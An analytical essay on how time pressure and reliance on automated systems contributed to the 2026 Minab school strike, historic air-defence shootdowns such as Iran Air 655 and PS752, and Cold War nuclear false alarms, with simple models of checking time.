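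Specialists in civilian harm might have provided another check. Earlier US safeguards included teams that advised commanders on the civilian environment around a target (Human Rights Watch, 2026). KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, reported the view of an unnamed former Pentagon official who linked the strike to cuts in these staff and thought the site looked civilian from the air. Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence on targeting until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Both come from the field that lost staff, so one would expect them to value it. Still, these specialists would have asked who used the buildings near the base, which an officer choosing munitions for a naval facility has no particular reason to ask.

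Cohen and colleagues report that officers at Central Command then turned the DIA's outdated data into coordinates. The public still does not know who gave the final approval. That person would have seen a file describing a naval facility on an established list, with nothing to suggest a school except the warning about the data's age.

### The strike and the death toll

A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at around 11:16 a.m. and the second hit less than a minute later. Airwars (2026), a British organisation that records civilian casualties, collected her account along with others that differ on the time by a few minutes or describe three strikes. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war. Many parents heard about the closure half an hour or less before the explosion and were still on their way when it happened.

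The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found in September that at least 156 people died in the strike, most of them children (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*, 2026). Airwars has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. In April the local prosecutor announced a final toll of 156, down from 168 reported earlier.

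The UN mission concluded that US forces had aimed a Tomahawk cruise missile at the school. The missile therefore went where its operators sent it, but they were mistaken about what was there. A Tomahawk has no pilot who might see children in a courtyard and turn away, so the last chance to notice the error came before launch.

The U.N. fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" (quoted in Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). The mission cannot bring criminal cases. Human Rights Watch points to a related duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. What is feasible depends partly on how much time the attacker has, so the cause of the shortage of time also matters legally.

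### Would more time have caught the error?

Albergotti's sources blame people and databases. They say analysts missed the changes in the satellite pictures and either overlooked public information about the school or failed to enter it in a database. Officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

On this account, a longer final review would have achieved little by itself. A reviewer with two days would have reached the same conclusion as one with ten minutes if both had the same old picture. Extra time helps if somebody uses it to get a new image or look up the building's name. The institution as a whole had plenty of time, about ten years after the fence went up and almost seven after the analyst's note, and Iran did nothing to shorten it. The delays came from an old database, missing connections between systems and too few people. Jack Shanahan,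 a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than human-led systems. The argument has some force, since comparing a list of buildings with a current map is tedious work that suits a computer. But in 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old for the field, though, and they measure object recognition in images, which is a different task from looking up an address.

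A more serious difficulty is the order of the checks. Albergotti reports that, by common practice, human reviewers who notice an anomaly send the target for computer analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Reviewers therefore used the software that could best detect a change only after they suspected one. It remains unclear whether anyone requested such an analysis for Minab. Running the comparison on every target first, and giving reviewers the list of differences, would have focused their effort where it was needed.

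Others suspect that the staff trusted Maven too much. When people assemble a target list in minutes instead of days, they have fewer chances to notice something odd. An old entry also looks more authoritative in a modern display, next to live data and a recommended weapon. Shanahan warned in Semafor of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review", though he was describing a future risk.

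The evidence that this happened at Minab is thin. The building probably came from a list that people had compiled by hand, so Maven may only have passed the mistake on. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. If commanders had believed whatever the software displayed, they would presumably have believed the alerts about old intelligence too. However, people may trust a system selectively, accepting a target that helps them meet a deadline while dismissing a warning that would delay them.

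More time would do little to correct this kind of overconfidence, because people who are sure of an entry have no reason to check it. If American staff were short of time, their own side caused the shortage, because Iran had no influence over how quickly they assembled a list of fixed buildings before the war. Maven may even have saved enough time in weapon planning to check some old entries, but nobody used that time to correct this one.

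CNN's sources blame the commanders' haste, and on their account time matters most. The commanders knew that the information needed checking, and checking takes analysts a certain number of hours. The Pentagon has not said how many analysts it had for this. As an illustration, suppose there were 50, each working ten hours a day:

| Time to check one target | 1,000 targets (the first day's suggestions) | 5,500 targets (hit in about 12 days) |
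|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | a third of a day | 1.8 days |
| 1 hour | 2 days | 11 days |
| 4 hours | 8 days | 44 days |

Ten minutes is enough to open a recent image and look the place up on a map. On these assumptions, the analysts could have checked the first day's list this way in one morning. With an hour for each target, they would have needed two days of work before the war and could then have stayed slightly ahead of the bombing. Only the four-hour check would have forced a much slower campaign. With only ten analysts, the work would have taken five times as long, but they could still have started with the targets that carried an alert and stood near houses.

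A short check would probably have identified the school, given the courtyard in the December picture and the public listings. But this is less certain than it looks in hindsight, because earlier reviewers had examined the building several times without changing the entry. One of CNN's sources said that officials "knew within days" of the strike how the mistake had happened, but by then they knew which of several thousand targets to look at. An analyst working through the whole list before the strike would have had to suspect every entry.

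The strongest argument for haste is surprise. In the first hours of a war, missiles are still in their sheds and commanders in their offices, and both may be gone by the evening. Iran's likely reaction set the deadline for striking these targets, so part of the shortage of time was inherent. For the Minab compound, the shortage was almost entirely induced, because buildings can't move and the United States had chosen when to start the war. It could have started with only the targets it had checked. Leaving a hundred doubtful buildings for the second week would have meant losing some surprise at those sites and none elsewhere.

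These explanations are compatible. According to Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed a series of failures, including old information that still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The missing database update made the error possible, and the commanders' decision to bypass the warnings removed the last good chance of finding it. The case for blaming Maven depends mainly on how people might have used it, and the available accounts contain little information about that.

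### The unpublished report and the changes since

US forces usually assess the results of a strike in three stages. Within a week of the Minab strike, analysts had completed the first two, which indicated that the United States was responsible. The third stage is a review of all the relevant intelligence, which almost always begins straight after a noteworthy strike. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review by early July. An American official said a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources disagreed and said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

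The general submitted findings in April. Central Command kept them because, the official said, the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The investigation had been nearly finished for months. In early December, there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published the report.

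The delay affects targeting. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with service members involved in the strike and allowed only a handful of officers to read them, although the interviews could have helped commanders still attacking Iran to avoid similar mistakes. The Pentagon and Central Command had also begun to restrict planning details that the services used to share widely. Secrecy can protect an operation, but it also makes an analyst with the right information less likely to reach the person approving a strike, as happened with the 2019 note.

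Central Command has said little in public about changes to its targeting procedures. In July, some two dozen Democratic senators were still asking Hegseth and Cooper what the department was doing to prevent a recurrence. The clearest development is from the wider Pentagon, which has unveiled an initiative for agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Decoder links the initiative to a proposal from targeting experts to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a person.

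Checking all 5,500 targets would be a good use of fast software. A program could do it overnight and leave analysts with perhaps a few hundred to examine properly. They would then have more time for each doubtful case without slowing the campaign. This would work only if commanders kept flagged targets off the strike list until somebody had cleared them, but in February they approved targets despite the alerts they already had.

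## Air defence decisions made in seconds or minutes

Nothing about the target at Minab forced anyone to hurry, but an air-defence crew has to decide before the object on their radar gets too close, because it may be attacking them. The object's speed determines how long they have.

### From radar contact to launch

When a radar detects an object, the computer gives it a track number and follows its position, speed and height. The crew tries to work out what it is. They query it with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that prompts an aircraft's transponder to send a code. They also compare its route with air corridors and timetables, look for radar emissions typical of a known aircraft, and call it on the radio. If the object still seems hostile, the commander obtains authority to fire if it has not already been given, and an operator assigns a weapon.

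Much of this evidence is ambiguous. An aircraft that doesn't answer a query could be an attacker, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or an airliner whose pilot is listening to another frequency.

The length of the decision window follows from distance and speed:

**decision window = (range at detection − range by which the crew must fire) ÷ closing speed**

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes detected Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf at 47 nautical miles. Its captain wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, because his missiles became less effective inside that range and a fighter could by then have launched its own. At about 5.5 miles a minute, the aircraft would cover the 37 miles to that point in 6.7 minutes. The decision to fire came 7 minutes and 5 seconds after detection. A missile travelling at 20 miles a minute would have covered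 the same 37 miles in less than two minutes.

A longer-range radar normally gives a crew more time to decide, but it could not have done so here, because the ship's radar detected the airliner as it took off.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The airliner had left Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both Iran's air force and civilian airlines, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combined radar, display and weapons system.

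The tapes recorded the Airbus climbing steadily inside a commercial corridor 20 miles wide. Its transponder sent one code throughout, in a mode that both civilian and military aircraft use.

About three minutes after take-off, however, the sailor responsible for identification saw a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that the code had come from another aircraft. The sailor had selected the airliner on his console, but his IFF indicator kept querying the area around the airport until he moved it by hand. A military aircraft on the ground there had probably replied, and unusual atmospheric conditions had carried the signal to the ship.

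He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member typed that label onto the large screen that the senior officers were watching. The officers could then mistake the crew's guess for something the radar had established. The screen also could not show altitude.

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He was also directing the gun battle. One gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. An officer called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The crew had told headquarters that they would fire at 20 miles, but Rogers held off at that point because the aircraft was not emitting fighter radar signals. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. Many were sent on a military channel, and Fogarty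 thought the pilot was probably too busy climbing to monitor the civilian distress frequency.

In the last half minute, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, when it was climbing through about 12,000 feet. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer might have confused range with altitude. The Navy's medical experts suspected "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distort new information to fit that belief. Several sailors later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner passed through that altitude only as it fell, about half a minute after the missiles hit.

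All 290 people on the airliner died. The captain's adviser on air warfare had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the petty officer's report without checking the console. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything" because he reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought that it might have been pivotal and that a quick look at the console would have exposed it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have settled the question. An unidentified aircraft was flying straight at the ship from a military airfield without answering, and it could also have attacked from 13,000 feet.

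Crowe's argument shows that a correct altitude would not have proved the aircraft harmless. But Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and he concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe himself repeated the error after the emergency, initially telling the public that the airliner had been diving outside its normal corridor.

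### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot crew made the opposite mistake by accepting the computer's wrong identification. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how they shot down a British jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board.

The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, was coming straight at it. Patriot's computer classifies objects automatically from their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry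 thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew queried the aircraft and got no answer, probably because its transponder had lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery's equipment. The crew's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through another battery and could not see the wider air picture. Seeing it would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

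The crew had about one minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew could not have known that, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

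The Register (2004) reported that on 2 April two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, attributed the shootdowns partly to a mismatch between Patriot's design and the war in which it was used. The system ran largely automatically, as it would need to under a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

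When real missiles are so few, even a very accurate classifier can produce a worrying share of false detections. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have added about four false missiles to the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the missile symbols would have been wrong. There were more chances for error than the number of sorties suggests, because up to 60 Patriot units were deployed and several could observe the same flight.

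The automation also had benefits. The board judged that Patriot had intercepted eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, and none caused any damage. It still recommended giving operators more oversight and control, along with better IFF and better links between air-defence systems. The Tornado case suggests that operators need all of these together, because a crew with no IFF reply and no view of the wider air picture has little reason to overrule the symbol on the screen, even if it has the authority to do so.

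### Flight 752 over Tehran

On 8 January 2020, a unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq used by American troops. It expected the United States to strike back and had moved mobile missile launchers near the airport.

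Iran's accident investigators blamed a chain of mistakes by the launcher's operator. They said the unit's direction system was 105 degrees out of alignment, and that he mistook the airliner for a threat and fired without permission. Their initial report had put the misalignment at 107 degrees, according to Binnie's *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*. BBC News' *Ukraine rejects Iran's final report on downing of flight PS752* reported their finding that the aircraft's condition, flight path and altitude had not contributed to the mistake.

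*The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021) accepts much of this sequence but disputes that it explains the disaster. Canada was not neutral, since it had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations. However, its team drew on classified intelligence as well as public evidence, and acknowledged where it found nothing to contradict Iran's account.

Because of the misalignment, an airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport probably seemed to be approaching from the direction of Iraq. An Iranian general later said that the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile and had 10 seconds to decide. The official times give him longer:

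| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects the airliner |
| 06:14:19 | He tries to notify the coordination centre, but the message does not get through |
| 06:14:39 | He fires the first missile |
| 06:15:09 | He fires the second missile |

He therefore had 43 seconds before the first launch and spent the last 20 without an answer from his superiors. Iran's stated procedure required him to wait for their approval, but he fired without it. The Canadian team could not confirm that he had tried to call his superiors.

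The launcher's speed and climb readings should have been reliable, because the misalignment would have changed the airliner's apparent direction but not its speed or climb. But the Canadian team did not know how precisely this model displayed altitude, and the launcher's identification friend or foe (IFF) system may have been incompatible with civilian transponders. An operator who relied on the launcher alone could not easily tell an airliner from a missile.

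His superiors had better information and far more time. About 17 minutes before take-off, the military had cleared the flight to start its engines. Nine other flights had left the airport that night, and the command could have discovered that the launcher's bearings were wrong by comparing any of those flights with the launcher's display. Iran maintained that the error arose when the unit moved 100 metres at 04:54, and that the launcher was then on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 departed. If so, the operator saw none of the four flights that left in between. The Canadian team found this hard to believe because the unit was on the highest alert.

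### When the machine was right

People looking for a general rule about trusting machines will get contradictory advice from these cases:

| | Iran Air 655 | RAF Tornado | Flight 752 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A steadily climbing aircraft | The symbol for an anti-radiation missile | A contact apparently coming from the direction of Iraq |
| What the crew believed | A descending F-14 was attacking | A missile was heading for the battery | A cruise missile was approaching |
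| Time available | 3 min 40 s after the captain learned of it | About 1 minute | 43 seconds from detection to launch |
| Missing check | Reading the altitude on the console | Comparing the track with the wider air picture | Waiting for approval |

Advice to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but the officers on the Vincennes needed to trust their radar more and their colleagues less. In Tehran, the operator would have had to doubt the bearing on his display while taking the speed and climb seriously.

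It would help a crew to know how the system arrived at each piece of information. The Aegis radar had measured the airliner's altitude, but a sailor had typed the F-14 label on the screen. Patriot's software assigned the missile symbol by applying very broad criteria to measurements. The launcher in Tehran measured a direction, but from the wrong starting point. A crew that knows these differences can decide which item to check first, although with a minute or less it may have time for only one check.

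### Expectation and the shortage of time

The crew of the Vincennes had several reasons to expect an attack. They had received intelligence warnings of unusual Iranian activity over the 4 July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another US warship, the Stark, the year before. Under standing guidance, crews were also supposed to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist later ordered his staff to correct that guidance. In the Tehran case, the air-defence network had warned its units several times of incoming cruise missiles, and the Iranian general described "fingers … hovering over buttons to fire".

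The best evidence that expectation mattered more than time comes from the American frigate Sides, which was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner during the same minutes. Some of its sailors identified the plane as an Iranian civilian flight, and its captain concluded that it was no threat. However, the crew of the Sides had an easier problem. Their ship was not in a gunfight, and one of the captain's reasons was that the aircraft's course would not bring it close to his ship.

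On the Vincennes, checking the aircraft's altitude would have taken a few seconds. With another minute, somebody might have done so, but the adviser trusted the people reporting to him and saw no reason to check. Their shared expectation of an attack probably did more harm than the lack of time. Expectation probably also did more harm than lack of time in the case of the operator in Tehran, although he had much less time and apparently no working link to his superiors. Time mattered more in the Tornado case, because a short delay would probably have changed the symbol on the screen. The expectation of attack in that case was largely built into the software's criteria and the missile crew's training.

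Expecting an attack doesn't usually lead to a shootdown, though. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf in 1988, and eight airliners left Tehran safely in the hours between Iran's missile strike and the departure of Flight 752. Each disaster also depended on a false clue, such as a stray code, a dead transponder or a misaligned launcher. We can't tell from these cases how often tense, rushed crews noticed their mistakes in time, because investigators mostly study the crews that didn't. Unlike accidents, laboratory experiments allow researchers to vary time pressure separately from the expectation of attack.

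Iran also created much of the time shortage itself. An air defence crew cannot slow an approaching aircraft, but Iran chose when to fire its missiles at the bases in Iraq and could have closed the airspace over Tehran first. The operator would still have had only seconds to judge a contact, but there would have been no departing airliners for him to mistake for missiles.

### Displays and training after the Vincennes

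Fogarty recommended adding altitude to the ship's large screens and finding a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft automatically. He also wanted missile exercises in which some targets flew like airliners and sent the codes airliners send. Crowe, who had visited a mock-up of the Aegis control room, asked for displays that separated crucial information from the rest. Fogarty and Crist called for research into how stress affected crews on such complex ships.

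The Navy later studied these problems in a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which covered both displays and training.

The displays that Fogarty and Crowe asked for address the failures on the Vincennes. If the large screen had shown the airliner's altitude, everyone could have seen that it contradicted the reports of a descent. Such a display also gives the crew more time to deliberate, because nobody has to look back and forth between consoles.

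A better display would have helped the Patriot crew less, because they lacked the information it needed to show. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off. The controller could then find a failed transponder at the start of the mission, in time to warn the aircrew and the missile batteries.

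## Missile warning and the time to check for a false alarm

People watching for a nuclear attack have more time than an air-defence crew, up to about half an hour if the missiles come from another continent. They also have several kinds of sensor to compare. But everyone from the radar operator to the president has to share that half hour, and a wrong decision could kill millions of people. No country has launched nuclear missiles because of a false alarm, although false alarms have been common. Declassified American records show how officers recognised some of them as false and how long it took.

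### From launch to the last moment for a decision

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the American system would detect an attack. Satellites would register the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch. Radars on the US coasts would pick up missiles from submarines within minutes, and radars further north would pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later. The system uses both kinds of sensor because they measure different things. A heat source on the ground can look as hot as a rocket motor to a satellite, but radar won't show it moving at several kilometres a second.

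The main command posts belonged to NORAD, Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon. NORAD is the US-Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack, and SAC then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Duty officers at these posts first held a missile display conference to work out what the sensors had detected. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The president joined at the last step, the missile attack conference.

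According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of land-based missiles and the northern radars about 15. Another system gave three to seven minutes' warning of missiles from submarines off the coast. The illustrative timeline below fits those figures. It assumes a flight of 30 minutes for land-based missiles and 10 for submarine missiles, and five minutes for an order to reach the crews and for their missiles to launch.

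| | Land-based missile | Submarine missile launched nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | minute 1 | minute 1 |
| Radar confirms it | minute 15 | minute 4 |
| Last moment for a decision | minute 25 | minute 5 |
| Impact | minute 30 | minute 10 |
| Time left after the satellite report | 24 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Time left after radar confirmation | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

Published estimates of the time available to check for a false alarm vary widely. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, use figures from the 1980s. They estimate that American leaders would have 15 to 25.5 minutes against land-based missiles if one kind of sensor is enough, and 8 to 22.5 minutes if they wait for both kinds. Against submarine missiles, they estimate at most 5.5 minutes with one kind of sensor and 2.5 with both, and their best guess with both is zero. They give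 Russian leaders less time in every case, and practically none against submarine missiles.

These minutes have to cover the conferences, the search for the president, the briefing and any deliberation. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote in a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. An enemy could also launch from land and sea at the same time. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the sensors and command posts, so the shorter deadline might apply to the whole attack.

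### Launch on warning

Leaders have to decide before impact only if they want to launch their missiles before the attacker can destroy them. *Launch on warning* means firing in response to data from the warning system, before any warhead has exploded. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses the term more narrowly, for a launch based on only one kind of sensor, and calls it *launch under attack* if both satellites and radar have to indicate an attack. Waiting for both rules out more false alarms but leaves less time to decide. In the timeline above, it leaves 14 minutes less if the attack comes from land-based missiles.

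The alternative to launching on warning is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. The deadline then depends on how long the surviving weapons and communications last, which for submarines at sea could be days or longer. A missile's flight time is fixed, but a government that has to decide within it is partly responsible for the time pressure, because it chose weapons and plans that require launching before the attack lands.

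For much of the Cold War, the Soviet Union planned to confirm a nuclear attack before retaliating. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it, because their radars could not detect missiles early enough and they expected a good part of their own force to survive. Under the procedure they developed, leaders who received a warning could issue a "preliminary command", which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. They would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory to confirm the attack. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

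Supporters of launch on warning argue that it deters an attack, because an enemy cannot destroy missiles that have already been launched. But it makes the use of nuclear weapons depend on sensors and computers. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought safeguards weakened in the late 1970s when American planners adopted a launch-under-attack option. Russia now mentions launch on warning openly. Its 2020 doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data that ballistic missiles were attacking Russia or its allies, and in 2024 it added massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks Russia may simply want to keep an attacker guessing, and that its basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

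### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American duty officers often investigate odd signals. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 conferences about detections that might have been a threat to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted only four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

One of the four came on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the West Coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. At 4 a.m. the Pentagon put William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, on a conference call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to Brzezinski that morning, Odom (1979) described hearing NORAD repeat its confidence in the system while he wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".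 Officers considered calling Brzezinski and the defence secretary but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. According to Hart and Goldwater, the object was a rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom noted that he could have instantly put the president on the line, but the president would have had only the same uncertain data.

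The next alarm, on 9 November, looked like a full-scale attack. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Jimmy Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* that a test scenario had entered NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because some sensors reported to them directly. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that the attack was not real. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to reach its own assessment.

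In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Gates writes in his memoir that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, called again to report 2,200, and called a third time to cancel the warning one minute before Brzezinski meant to ring Carter. Gates dates these calls to 9 November, but the details fit an alarm the following June at least as well, since that one began at 2:26 a.m. and displays showed 2,020 missiles.

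Harold Brown, the defence secretary, assured Carter that nobody would connect the test computer to the live system again without warning. But Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused it.

Three more alarms, with a different cause, followed within ten days in 1980. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, describes each one. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. On 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200. SAC took less than two minutes to order its bomber crews to their aircraft, and had them start their engines. Six minutes after the first signal, the display showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's display remained blank for 12 minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and later 220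 that had supposedly already landed.

NORAD constantly sent other command posts test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and showed no missiles, and its staff could not see what their computer was sending to the other command posts.

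The formal process took 32 minutes, longer than a missile needs to arrive, but the duty officers were unsure for much less time. Brown wrote that they thought from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. They could see on the same boards that no satellite or radar had detected anything. The command posts were also getting different numbers, which changed in a way that made no sense for an attack. The officers spent most of the remaining time looking for the source of the error and ending the alert in an orderly way. Some procedures continued anyway, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

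Engineers then changed the software to catch the fault, but it missed the fault when it recurred on 6 June. SAC's crews started their engines again and stood down after 17 minutes, although NORAD had already declared that it had no confidence in the displays. The next changes were more useful. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages, and under most conditions SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

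Brown and the senators both concluded that people had corrected the computers and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts, given their confusion while searching for the fault, could have coped with a genuine attack that began with stray data. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, was less reassured. He argued that officers might have launched the bombers or gone further if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment, or if relations had been very tense.

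### The Soviet and Russian alarms of 1983 and 1995

Much less is certain about the Soviet cases. Podvig found virtually no documents, and most accounts depend on memoirs and interviews.

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. The system had been in service for less than a year. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but they could not see any missiles in the picture from the satellite. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported that the alarm was false. A commission later reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

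According to Podvig, the alarm apparently went up the whole chain automatically, as others had before, and Petrov's assessment followed it. In the more familiar version, which the Arms Control Association repeats, Petrov defied protocol by refusing to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig found no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, which would probably have led to the preliminary command at most. He therefore considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. Documents are scarce, so it is hard to be sure, but his account of the procedure explains why one officer's mistake would not have been enough to start a war.

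Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even though relations with the United States were very bad that autumn and the KGB was running a programme, described in the next section, to predict a Western attack. He also reasoned that the United States would not begin an attack with a handful of missiles, and he knew that the new system was unreliable. His expectations helped him recognise the false alarm. Five years later, the crew of the Vincennes were misled because they expected an attack.

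In January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a research rocket towards the North Pole. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the same site. A Russian radar detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, the terminal through which Russian leaders confer and authorise a launch. Podvig doubts that he used it, because no well-informed and disinterested source has confirmed the claim and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

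There is no reliable figure for how long the doubt lasted in either alarm. Podvig describes a case from January 1978 that gives a better idea of the timing. A radar commander in the Soviet Far East ran a training programme for a visiting official without telling his superiors, and every higher command centre received a warning of a missile attack from China. Officers cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles would have landed.

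### How many alarms would outlast the time available?

Most false alarms end quickly, so the dangerous ones are those that officers cannot explain before the deadline. A simple model shows how strongly their number depends on time. Let λ (lambda) be the number of false alarms a year, τ (tau) the average time needed to resolve one, and T the time available for checking. If an unresolved alarm is equally likely to be resolved in each further minute, its duration has an exponential distribution, and the share of alarms that last longer than T is e^(−T/τ). The expected number still unresolved at the deadline is therefore:

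**unresolved alarms a year = λe^(−T/τ)**

Suppose there are 10 alarms a year and each takes 2 minutes to resolve on average. With 10 minutes for checking, about one alarm every 15 years remains unresolved. Cutting the time to 6 minutes raises that to one every two years, more than seven times as often. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any country's system.

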